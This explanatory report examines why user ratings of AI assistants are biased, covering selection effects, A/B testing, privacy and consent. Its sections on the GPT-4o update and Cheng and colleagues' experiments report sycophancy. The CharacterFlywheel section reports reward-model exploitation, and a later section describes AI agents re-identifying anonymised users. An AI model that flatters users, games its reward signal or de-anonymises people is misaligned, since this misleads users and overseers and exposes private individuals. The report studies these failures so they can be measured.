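In the BlenderBot 3 data, users in ordinary conversations liked 2.6% of the bot's messages and flagged 2.4%. In adversarial conversations, they liked 1.5% and flagged 1.6%. But Xu and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged 22.8% of the bot's messages bad in adversarial conversations and 14.5% in ordinary ones. A team that relied on flags alone would conclude that the bot did better in adversarial conversations, when it did worse.

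The mix of people who respond can also change over time. The Anthropic paper *Who's in Charge?* warns that rated conversations differ from Claude's general traffic and may overrepresent problems. It adds that as models improve, fewer users may report basic failures, so other problems will make up more of the feedback. Suppose a company receives 900 complaints about errors and 100 about bad personal advice. If complaints about errors fall by half, the share about advice rises from 10% to about 18%, even though no more people received bad advice.

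### Which answers draw a reaction

The clearest evidence that people rate selectively comes from music ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied listeners to Yahoo!'s internet radio, who could rate any song as it played, and asked them to rate ten more songs picked at random. Among the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs they had chosen to rate.

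When someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings usually agreed, so the listeners had not simply become stricter. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. For songs they loved, 94% said they gave a rating "very often," compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

The radio study has two complications. Participants volunteered by clicking a link, and listeners' ratings influenced which songs the station played, so they heard more music they liked. But *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compared ratings of self-chosen and random songs from the same 2,361 people and still found different patterns, which a difference between two groups of people cannot explain. Ratings of self-chosen songs clustered at one and five stars, while random songs received few high ratings.

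Chatbot users are also selective about what they rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in public use, reports that people often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and instead reacted to the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodbyes are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. If image-making becomes more popular, the overall ratio may change even though neither feature has improved.

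According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), implicit feedback such as copying has the same problem, because some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

### Asking a random sample

Even if a company asks a random sample of users for a rating, many will ignore the request. The company still has to assume that those who answer are as satisfied, on average, as those who don't.

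An experiment on Airbnb suggests that this assumption can fail. In *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), guests at some listings could earn a reward for leaving a review. These listings received a smaller share of five-star reviews and a larger share of two- to four-star reviews than the comparison group. The paper concludes that guests with mediocre experiences had been more likely to stay silent. Airbnb's ordinary ratings were therefore too high, whereas the thumbs-up share in the example above was too low, so a team can't assume that the bias has the same direction in every product.

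A team can avoid guessing about silent users by calculating bounds, the lowest and highest possible values. In the earlier example of random requests, 1,000 of the 5,000 people asked gave a rating, and 900 of them were satisfied. If none of the other 4,000 were satisfied, the true share of satisfied users would be 900 / 5,000 = 18%. If all of them were, it would be 4,900 / 5,000 = 98%. This range is far wider than the two-point margin of sampling error.

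A higher response rate narrows the range in which the true share of satisfied users can lie. If 4,000 of 5,000 people reply and 90% of them are satisfied, the share among all 5,000 is between 72% and 92%. A team may therefore learn more by following up with people who ignored the first request than by sending the request to more people.

For rating buttons, the bounds are almost useless. With 85 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down from 10,000 users, anywhere from 1% to 99% of users could be satisfied. An assumption about response rates can narrow this range. Morandi and Viswanathan consider it typical for dissatisfied users to be 1.5 to 6 times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied users. If that holds for this product, between 68% and 89% of its users are satisfied. Under the new layout, the same assumption gives a range of 81% to 94%. The two ranges overlap, so the rise in the thumbs-up share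 of ratings from 59% to 74% is not good evidence of an improvement.

### Weighting the responses

The weighting described earlier for stratified samples can also correct for some groups responding more often than others. Suppose half of an assistant's conversations are about coding and half about writing, but 800 of 1,000 ratings concern coding. If 50% of the coding ratings and 90% of the writing ratings are positive, 58% are positive overall. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%.

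This is right only if, within each topic, users who respond are as satisfied as users who don't. If dissatisfied programmers are more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the 50% is too low, and the weighted total includes that error.

Morandi and Viswanathan measured how much missing feedback distorts ratings by simulating feedback on answers that GPT-4 had already scored. By GPT-4's scores, about 62% of the answers were good. When response rates depended only on the topic, weighting the ratings by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, 26% of the ratings were positive, and weighting by topic raised the estimate only to 38%.

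A method that also used rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond came closer, with an estimate of 55%. Its range of plausible values was wide, from 38% to 72%. The test also favored the method, because the assumed response rate for satisfied users centered on 7%, exactly the simulation's average.

A real company doesn't know that rate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating it from the observed ratings by provisionally assuming that about half of users are satisfied. In the example with 85 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, this gives response rates of 1.7% and 1.2%. Those rates imply that half of users are satisfied, but only because the calculation assumed it. Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend a safer check, in which people judge a small sample of conversations, including unrated ones, and the company compares the result with the estimate.

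Weighting by age or ethnicity can let a few unusual people move the result. If people over 55 are 30% of users but give 5% of the ratings, each of their ratings must count for six times its share of the data. The team also has to decide whom the result should represent. Petrova and colleagues weighted theirs to match the American and British censuses, which suits a question about the public. A company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied should weight to match its customers.

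Simulated users are a poor substitute for people who don't give feedback. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years to compare four models, and GPT-4o simulated each of them in a parallel experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the real people. But they predicted individual judgments poorly, chose different topics, and were much more alike than the real people were.

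### What an A/B test can and cannot fix

An A/B test deals with a different problem, which is that ratings can change from one month to the next because the users have changed. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant makes the groups alike on average, including in ways the company hasn't measured. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the company can attribute the difference to the versions.

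Randomly assigning users to versions does not make the people who respond typical. Suppose version A satisfies 85% of its users and version B satisfies 88%, and that, as before, 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users respond. The thumbs-up share is then 59% for A and 65% for B. The test correctly ranks B higher, but it shows a gap of six points when the real one is three.

An A/B test can also pick the wrong winner if one version changes who responds. The new layout in the first example would beat the old one by 15 points with the same model, and would still win with a worse model. Similarly, since chatbot users often don't rate clarifying questions, a version that asks more of them may earn fewer thumbs-up per message, even if people prefer the answers they eventually get.

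Teams can catch some of these problems by looking at the counts behind a ratio. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) warns that ratios such as likes per video play mislead easily. If a new version raises plays by 10% and likes by 5%, likes per play fall by almost 5%, although both changes are welcome. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) recommends examining the two counts separately whenever a version affects the denominator. In the layout example, the team would see that thumbs-up doubled while thumbs-down stayed at 60. If more people had become satisfied, thumbs-down should have fallen, so the team would have reason to suspect that the button layout caused the increase.

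The company can also lose records from one group without noticing. Suppose each user has an equal chance of getting either version, but the company has records for 10,000 people in one group and 9,500 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 3,000 tests. Perhaps the new version sometimes crashes before it sends any data, which would leave out the people who had the worst experience. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) treats an unexpected imbalance as a sign of selection bias that invalidates the test's conclusions.

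Checking group sizes only at assignment would miss this. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends checking them at every step up to the point where users would first encounter the change. The company should then compare everyone who reached that point, including users for whom the new version failed to load.

Most users never rate anything, so an A/B test of a new version is better judged mainly by a measure that exists for everyone in both groups, such as whether they come back the following week. Ratings can then help explain the result. The test still covers only people who were using the product at the time, so it can't show whether the new version would have kept those who had already left.

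## Liking an answer and being well served by it

An A/B test can show which version of an assistant users prefer, but that version may serve them worse. People may give an answer a thumbs-up because it solved their problem, because it looked as if it would, or because it was pleasant to read, and the rating doesn't show which.

### Four things a rating may track

The assistant gave the taxpayer the wrong date, and it told another user, who had described a quarrel with her sister, that she was right.

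| What a rating may track | The wrong tax date | The quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Relief at a quick, clear reply | Comfort |
| Perceived usefulness | The date seems to be what she needed | The answer seems to explain what happened |
| Success at the task | It failed, because the date is wrong | It depends on whether she wanted comfort or an outside opinion |
| Longer-term interest | She may pay a penalty | The quarrel may last longer |

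The four often agree. Code that works is satisfying, looks useful, does the job and causes no trouble later. They are most likely to differ when the user cannot check the answer or when its effects take time to appear.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that users felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment with an AI adjusted to seek a relationship with them than with one adjusted to avoid it. This lift faded over repeated sessions, and the users' psychosocial health did not improve. Ratings from only the first few sessions would have shown the lift but neither of these later results.

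### The argument for trusting approval

Treating approval as a measure of quality assumes that users know what they want, can tell whether they got it, and report it faithfully. If all three assumptions hold, nobody is better placed to judge an answer than the person who asked for it.

The first premise is the most secure, because the studies of annotators showed that outsiders guess badly at what users want and feel. But a user can want two things that conflict. Someone who asks about a quarrel may want an honest outside opinion and also hope to hear that she was right, and her rating doesn't show which wish the answer satisfied.

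Whether the second premise holds depends on the subject. A programmer can check an answer by running the code, but people who ask a question that requires expertise usually do so because they don't know the answer. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated correct answers only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones on a five-point scale. Users still notice some faults. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. This offers less protection against a false claim supported by a convincing argument.

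Politeness and low expectations weaken the third premise. Politeness may affect messages more than ratings. Potteiger's customer, for example, thanked the agent and then gave the lowest score. But people can also rate generously. One student in Ojewale and colleagues' study asked for 25 reputable sources, found only 4 of them useful, and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The student may have been polite, expected little, or valued those four sources highly.

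Even users who want to report a problem may be unable to describe it. Some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed knew what they wanted but could not phrase it so that the model understood. Their complaints showed that they were dissatisfied but not what should change.

### What flattery does to a rating

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how it affects people's judgment and their ratings.

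In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which members of an online forum had judged that the narrator was in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or agreed with the forum, and responded as if they were the narrator. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. The table compares people who got sycophantic answers with those who did not.

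| | Conflict they read about | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The first experiment gives clearer evidence that people can prefer a worse answer, because it had an outside verdict on who was wrong. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who grew more confident may have been right. Both experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what they did, so some may have apologized anyway. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of this work in *Science*, covering three experiments with 2,405 people, and again found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to make amends.

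Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A team that judges a new version by whether users return avoids the problem of missing ratings but may still reward flattery.

Some effects of flattery develop outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks. They generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used a sycophantic AI than among those who used a neutral one. The difference is small, and asking an AI for advice isn't harmful in itself, but ratings of single answers could not have measured this difference.

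### High ratings and failed tasks

Ojewale and colleagues' study of student reports, MonitrLLM, shows that average satisfaction can be high even when many conversations fail. Over two weeks, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyze 194. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, and 79.9% of conversations got a 4 or a 5. Yet 23.1% of the conversations had failed.

These figures are compatible because failed conversations still averaged 3.02, against 4.54 for the others. If the failure rate doubled to 46.2% and these two averages stayed the same, overall satisfaction would fall only to 3.84, which a team watching the average might mistake for a minor dip.

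The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's rating or comment indicated that the goal had not been met, so low ratings and failure are connected by definition. The 23.1% also excludes errors that students never noticed. Errors they partly noticed may explain why conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57, while those in which the student kept trying without success averaged 2.60. In one conversation with 16 follow-ups, the student gave a 4 and wrote that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate, a problem that neither the rating nor the transcript had suggested.

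Failure was 2.5 times as common in conversations with at least one follow-up (30.0%) as in those with a single request (12.0%). The follow-ups may not have caused the failures, since a bad first answer gives people a reason to write again. Either way, a long conversation is poor evidence that the user was satisfied, as the Google developers' logs also suggested.

The sample is small enough that sampling error alone would allow a true ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.9. The real uncertainty is greater because the same 25 students supplied all the analyzed conversations and chose which ones to report. The study is therefore stronger evidence that ratings and outcomes can diverge than it is of how often they diverge.

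### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that is the best-known case of approval misleading a company.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

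Before the launch, the model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the model.

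The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

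OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy gets its own tests before release.
- Hands-on testing by experts carries more weight in the decision.
- Some users may be able to volunteer to try a model and comment on it before launch.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

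The case shows a weakness in the A/B test. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. A model trained on thumbs data would be expected to get good thumbs ratings, so those ratings were not independent evidence that the model had improved. The other two measures may also favor agreeable answers if ChatGPT's users resemble the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

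The case doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. To separate the effects of the three changes it named, it would have needed to train and compare up to eight versions, one for each combination. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also reviewed user feedback in the days after the launch, along with other evidence, so feedback may have helped it correct the problem even though feedback had helped to mislead it before release.

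### Models that learn to predict a thumbs-up

Meta found related problems when it trained models to predict users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how the company developed 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained smaller models to read a conversation and the character's latest reply, then estimate the chance that the user would press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down or keep talking.

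A predictor of this kind learns whatever correlates with a thumbs-up in the data. Meta's users often left clarifying questions unrated and pressed thumbs-up as they said goodbye, so the predictors scored long answers above questions and gave high scores to thanks and good wishes. They also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation, which is weak evidence of the latest reply's quality.

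The predictors could score well just by recognizing the type of use. Suppose half the rated replies involve making images, with 90% thumbs-up, and half involve romantic role-play, with 60%. Given one liked and one disliked reply chosen at random, a predictor that always picks the image reply, and guesses when both are of the same type, will pick the liked one 70% of the time. It would look fairly accurate but be useless for choosing between two replies in the same conversation.

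Meta concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. It relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, and used the predictors of thumbs-up and continued conversation as additional scores when selecting training examples.

Preferences predicted from annotators' choices can also mislead. Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time in users' conversations, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time in conversations from internal testing. In the live test, the new version barely changed how regularly people used the characters (+0.05%), and active users used them 2.9% less. The researchers blamed overfitting, meaning that version 12 had learned to exploit quirks of the reward model. They now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

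Meta measured success by engagement, which is different from all four things in the table above. People may use a character more because it cheers them up or because they find it hard to stop. Meta could therefore use the live tests to identify replies that a reward model wrongly scored as engaging, but not to determine whether people were better off.

### How users rated potentially disempowering conversations

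The Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?* compares ratings with disempowerment, a possible harm to the user's longer-term interest. It considers people disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgments stop being their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these outcomes.

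| Potential for | A severe example |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that a government plot against the user is real |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on Claude alone to say what is right |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe grade was for potential for distorted beliefs, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

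The researchers applied the same method to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than this on all three measures.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying that it didn't sound like them. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on judgments that were not theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if they didn't know the beliefs were false.

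The low ratings after regretted actions are less informative than they look, because expressions of regret were one of the signs used to select those conversations. People who regretted a message but never told Claude would not be included.

The finding about potential harm also has weaknesses. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, and the comparison of ratings depends on telling them apart. Timing may also explain part of the result. The share of thumbs-up and the share of potentially disempowering conversations both rose over the period, so more of these conversations came from months when ratings were higher overall. The highest monthly share of thumbs-up was 83.7%, so timing alone could put these conversations up to four points above the average. Comparing ratings within each month would remove this effect.

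The study is good evidence that a company can't reliably detect disempowering conversations from thumbs ratings. It is weaker evidence that users prefer an answer because it is disempowering, partly because no one knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

### The objection that this is paternalistic

A critic could say that adults are entitled to decide what is good for them. If a user wants comfort after a quarrel and gets it, a reviewer who marks the answer as a failure is substituting his values for hers. He may also be wrong about her life, since he has read only a few paragraphs about it. Anthropic points out that the users in its study were not passively manipulated, since they asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the reply.

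One of the study's invented test cases supports this objection. A tired user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to just decide for her. Both answers tell her to eat and then return to the report. The first gives brisk instructions, while the second adds that she knows her own situation best and asks what feels doable. The researchers' grading model classed the first as supporting disempowerment, although it did what she asked and gave much the same advice as the second. A model trained to predict human preferences scored the first answer higher, and many tired people would prefer it too.

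The objection is much weaker for matters of fact. The taxpayer wanted the real deadline, so a reviewer who marks the wrong date as a failure is applying the taxpayer's own standard with information she lacked. A useful test is whether the user would change her rating if she knew what the reviewer knows. The taxpayer surely would, but the user who got the comforting answer might not, even after hearing her sister's side.

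*Who's in Charge?* tries to answer the objection by defining harm in terms of the user's own values, and warns that an AI that imposes better values would itself be disempowering. That principle is easier to apply when users express regret than when a grader has to guess from a transcript. A company can also measure outcomes without overriding anyone. It can record both that a user liked an answer and that it was wrong, then decide separately whether the assistant should behave differently.

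### Asking about purpose and outcome

Asking users what they were trying to do and whether it worked helps distinguish answers that served them well from answers they merely liked. MonitrLLM's form asked students to describe the conversation, its purpose and how it went, paste a link to it, and rate their satisfaction. The comments revealed problems that were not apparent from the ratings. For example, a tenth of one conversation rated 4 out of 5 was inaccurate.

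The extra effort of filling in five fields reduces the number of reports. The researchers encouraged the students to log at least one conversation a day, which would have produced at least 364 reports in two weeks. They got 206, even though students could win a $50 gift card in a raffle. Ordinary users have less reason to make that effort, so a company might ask a random few of them one concrete question, such as "Did the code run?"

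Users' answers to questions about outcomes still depend on what they know at the time. The taxpayer, for example, would have said yes if asked whether she had found her deadline.

### Asking again later

A delayed question lets people judge an answer by what happened after they received it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Of those who did, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, and the researchers measured well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later.

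Following the assistant's advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation, according to a summary of *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The comparison group is essential because someone who feels better two weeks after a bad day might have felt better anyway, and without that group evaluators would credit the assistant for the improvement.

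Some effects may appear only after a delay. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) studied people who stopped using AI for a time. The groups did not differ significantly in their sense of competence and autonomy when the experiment ended, but they did two weeks later. This is only modest evidence of a delayed effect, because a study that tests many outcomes may find a significant difference in one of them by chance.

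The delay before asking users to rate an answer again has to suit the task. A day is long enough to learn whether a recipe worked, but it may take months to learn whether tax advice did. Some people will have forgotten the answer by then, and many won't reply, so a team should compare the first and second ratings of those who do. Suppose 1,000 users rate an answer, 90% of them positively, and 300 of them rate it again a month later, 80% positively. If 95% of those 300 were positive at first, approval among them fell by 15 points, rather than the 10-point difference between the two totals.

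### Pairing ratings with expert review

Because experts and users notice different faults, the answers on which they disagree are the most useful to read.

| | Expert approves | Expert objects |
|---|---|---|
| User approves | Probably a good answer | Flattery, an error the user missed, or an expert who misunderstood the request |
| User objects | An unwelcome truth, or a need the expert could not see | Probably a bad answer |

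A team can use the top row to check whether a rise in approval reflects better answers. Suppose a new version raises the share of thumbs-up from 80% to 85%, but the share of liked answers that experts reject also rises, from 10% to 20%. Out of 100 rated answers, the number that both users and experts approve of then falls from 72 to 68.

Experts may also be swayed by charm, so they should be asked specific questions. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with popular advice from Reddit. They ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, an exception that would not have shown up in a single overall score.

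A company should also decide before the test what effect an expert's objection can have. OpenAI already had good A/B results for GPT-4o when it had to weigh them against its testers' unease about the model, and it went with the A/B results.

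## Consent, privacy and retention of conversations

The company has to keep a conversation and let other people read it before experts can check an answer or a team can ask the user about it a month later. A user can permit this with one click, without seeing how much they are sharing.

### What a rating hands over

In late 2026, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gives the company much more than the rating. The table covers personal accounts and draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

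| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini, with "Keep activity" off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes with a rating | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, with any custom style or preferences | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps |
| How long the company keeps it | No separate period stated | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| How long it keeps an unrated chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | The same, or up to 5 years if the user allows training | 72 hours |
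| May it train on a rated chat if the user has refused training? | Yes | Yes, since the feedback terms make no exception | Yes |

When Gemini's "Keep activity" setting is on, Google saves the user's chats and can train on them. It deletes the chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period.

Suppose the man in Ireland who spotted the wrong tax date had pasted in his letter from the tax authority, with his name and address. His thumbs-down would send the letter along with the complaint. On Gemini, it might also send a question he had asked that morning about a rash, because feedback there can include conversations from the previous 24 hours. He could repeat the tax question in a new conversation and rate the answer there, but on Gemini the 24-hour window would still cover the old conversation. On the other assistants, the new conversation would leave out the letter, but the reviewer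 might no longer learn that he lives in Ireland.

Employees can also give away their employer's data by rating a response. Anthropic does not train on its business customers' conversations by default, but if an employee gives a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

People may read what users send. At Google, trained teams review feedback, and the company warns users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors open conversations to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models, and it sends some content to outside companies for annotation. It doesn't allow access for model improvement when a user has opted out, but it doesn't explain whether that still holds once the user rates an answer.

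Anthropic and Google both separate feedback from the user's account. This protects users' identities from reviewers, but it also makes a shared conversation hard to withdraw. If a Gemini user deletes all her activity, Google keeps the chats that reviewers have already seen, because it no longer connects them to her. OpenAI also keeps deleted chats that it has already de-identified. Courts can also override a deletion schedule, as one did with OpenAI during its lawsuit with The New York Times.

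Companies have some reason to keep feedback longer than 30 days. Anthropic's study of disempowerment compared rated conversations spanning more than a year, and a team may want to recheck old complaints against new guidelines. But few models stay in use for five years, and a team that only needs a trend can keep the verdicts and delete the text of the conversations.

### Four ways to get consent for research

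Researchers who want to study or publish conversations can ask users for them in four main ways. The method affects who takes part and what they are willing to type.

The simplest way to ask for consent is a checkbox or setting in a product that people already use. Meta, for example, released BlenderBot 3 conversations only from users who had agreed to share them. These people were using the product for their own purposes, so their requests should resemble those of other users, though this depends on the default. A box that is ticked by default includes people who never noticed it, which makes the sample more representative but the consent weaker. OpenAI's training setting is on until the user turns it off, while Anthropic asks users to choose.

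A second method is to offer free access in exchange for the conversations, as WildChat did. This attracts people who cannot or will not pay, but gives people who already have a subscription little reason to take part. It also attracts bots. While cleaning WildChat for *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) found conversations from different users with the same opening or ending, most of which came from bots. Consent is also less voluntary than it appears if users have no other way to access the model.

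People can also donate conversations through a browser extension. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, describe one that records chats automatically, shows a banner with a pause button, and waits 24 hours before uploading anything. Users can delete conversations during that time or ask for their removal later, but the researchers warn that somebody has very likely downloaded a copy by then. In a test with ten people, half used the extension's window to rate or delete conversations.

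An extension that lets people choose which conversations to publish gives them real control, but it makes the data less representative. Few people will install it, and those who do will probably delete the conversations that embarrass them. A failure rate for medical or relationship advice would then cover only the conversations they were willing to publish.

Researchers can avoid some of this self-censorship by asking for conversations that people had before they knew anyone would study them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. Data collected this way still excludes people who would not sell their history at any price.

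The last method is to release votes as open data. Visitors to compar:IA, the French government's voting site, tick a box that allows reuse of their data. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills program. Science, technology and education make up about 32% of the topics.

Before publication, a model checks each conversation for personal data. If it finds any, the team drops the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of the total. The filter probably removes a larger share of conversations on some topics than on others. For example, if 10% of conversations are about health, and the filter removes 30% of those and 2% of the rest, it removes only 4.8% overall, but the share about health falls from 10% to 7.4%.

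### Why removing names is not enough

A conversation without names, addresses or phone numbers can still identify someone through a combination of details. Suppose a woman in a city of 200,000 mentions that she is a midwife (1 person in 1,000), has twins (1 in 50) and moved there last spring (1 in 20). If these facts are independent, about 200 people in the city are midwives, and about 4 of them have twins. The expected number who also moved there last spring is 0.2, so she is probably the only one.

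*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports a real case in which an AI agent searched 1,916 ChatGPT sessions whose identifiers had been masked and correctly named one of at most 12 possible users. The agent narrowed the candidates by location, employer, role, research topic and publications, then matched events in the chats to public career histories. All the clues came from ordinary use of the assistant, though one success doesn't show how often this works.

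A better estimate of how many people can be identified comes from 1,250 anonymized interviews that Anthropic released about how people use AI at work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had AI agents try to identify the interviewees and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up after several rounds of checking. The true number of identifiable people may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of names to check against.

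Wen and Li therefore also built a test with known answers. A model wrote 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit, and agents tried to identify those people. The best agents, which could search the web, identified the person in about 48% of the interviews. Masking names, places and organizations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that the agents could identify, at least one agent still identified the person 85% of the time after masking. Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy.

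These people had public web pages, so they were easier to find than most users would be. But an attacker does not need to find everyone, and Wen and Li found that for each of the six strongest agents with web search, between 89% and 97% of the names it marked as high-confidence were right.

A company may also be able to recognize its own users by what they write. Pham and colleagues took the most recent quarter of two collections, WildChat and SWE-Chat, a set of coding sessions, and treated the authors as unknown. They matched each conversation with the most similar earlier one by a known author. They set the method to wrongly match 10% of the people who had no earlier conversations. The method linked at least one conversation to the right author for 50% to 75% of SWE-Chat's developers, but for at most about 10% of WildChat's users. Using software to rewrite the messages and hide personal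 details and style made almost no difference.

The figure for developers is based on only about 30 people, who may have kept returning to the same projects. The WildChat result would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because among 1,000 returning users and 1,000 new ones, the method would correctly link about 100 people and wrongly link at least as many. Still, removing the link to an account does not by itself make a rated conversation anonymous. Anthropic promises not to combine feedback with a user's other conversations, and OpenAI (2026) promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. These promises do not bind someone who steals the data or downloads a public dataset.

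A model can guess a user's demographic traits from their conversations even when nobody can name the user. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which people stated their age, gender or similar facts, then had a model infer these from the rest of each history. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men, partly because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and it placed nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age group. A team that used such guesses to weight its feedback by gender or age, hoping to correct for selection bias, would therefore introduce a new error.

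### When the context is the clue

To judge an answer, annotators often need the details that identify the user. For example, the only vet on a small island might ask whether he can deduct the cost of boat trips to farms. Anyone who knows the island could identify him from the question, but if the team masks his job, the island and the boat, annotators can't tell whether the answer was right.

Showing annotators only the last message would not solve the problem. In the commercial logs that *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) analyzed, about half of what defined a user's final request appeared only in earlier turns. In the PRISM conversations, the share was about 45%.

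A team can sometimes replace a detail with a broader one. For example, "self-employed, travels to clients by water" preserves most of a tax question and fits many more people. But someone must read the original to decide which details matter. Termignon and colleagues chose not to mask parts of conversations because masking can miss identifying clues, distort the meaning or still leave the person identifiable.

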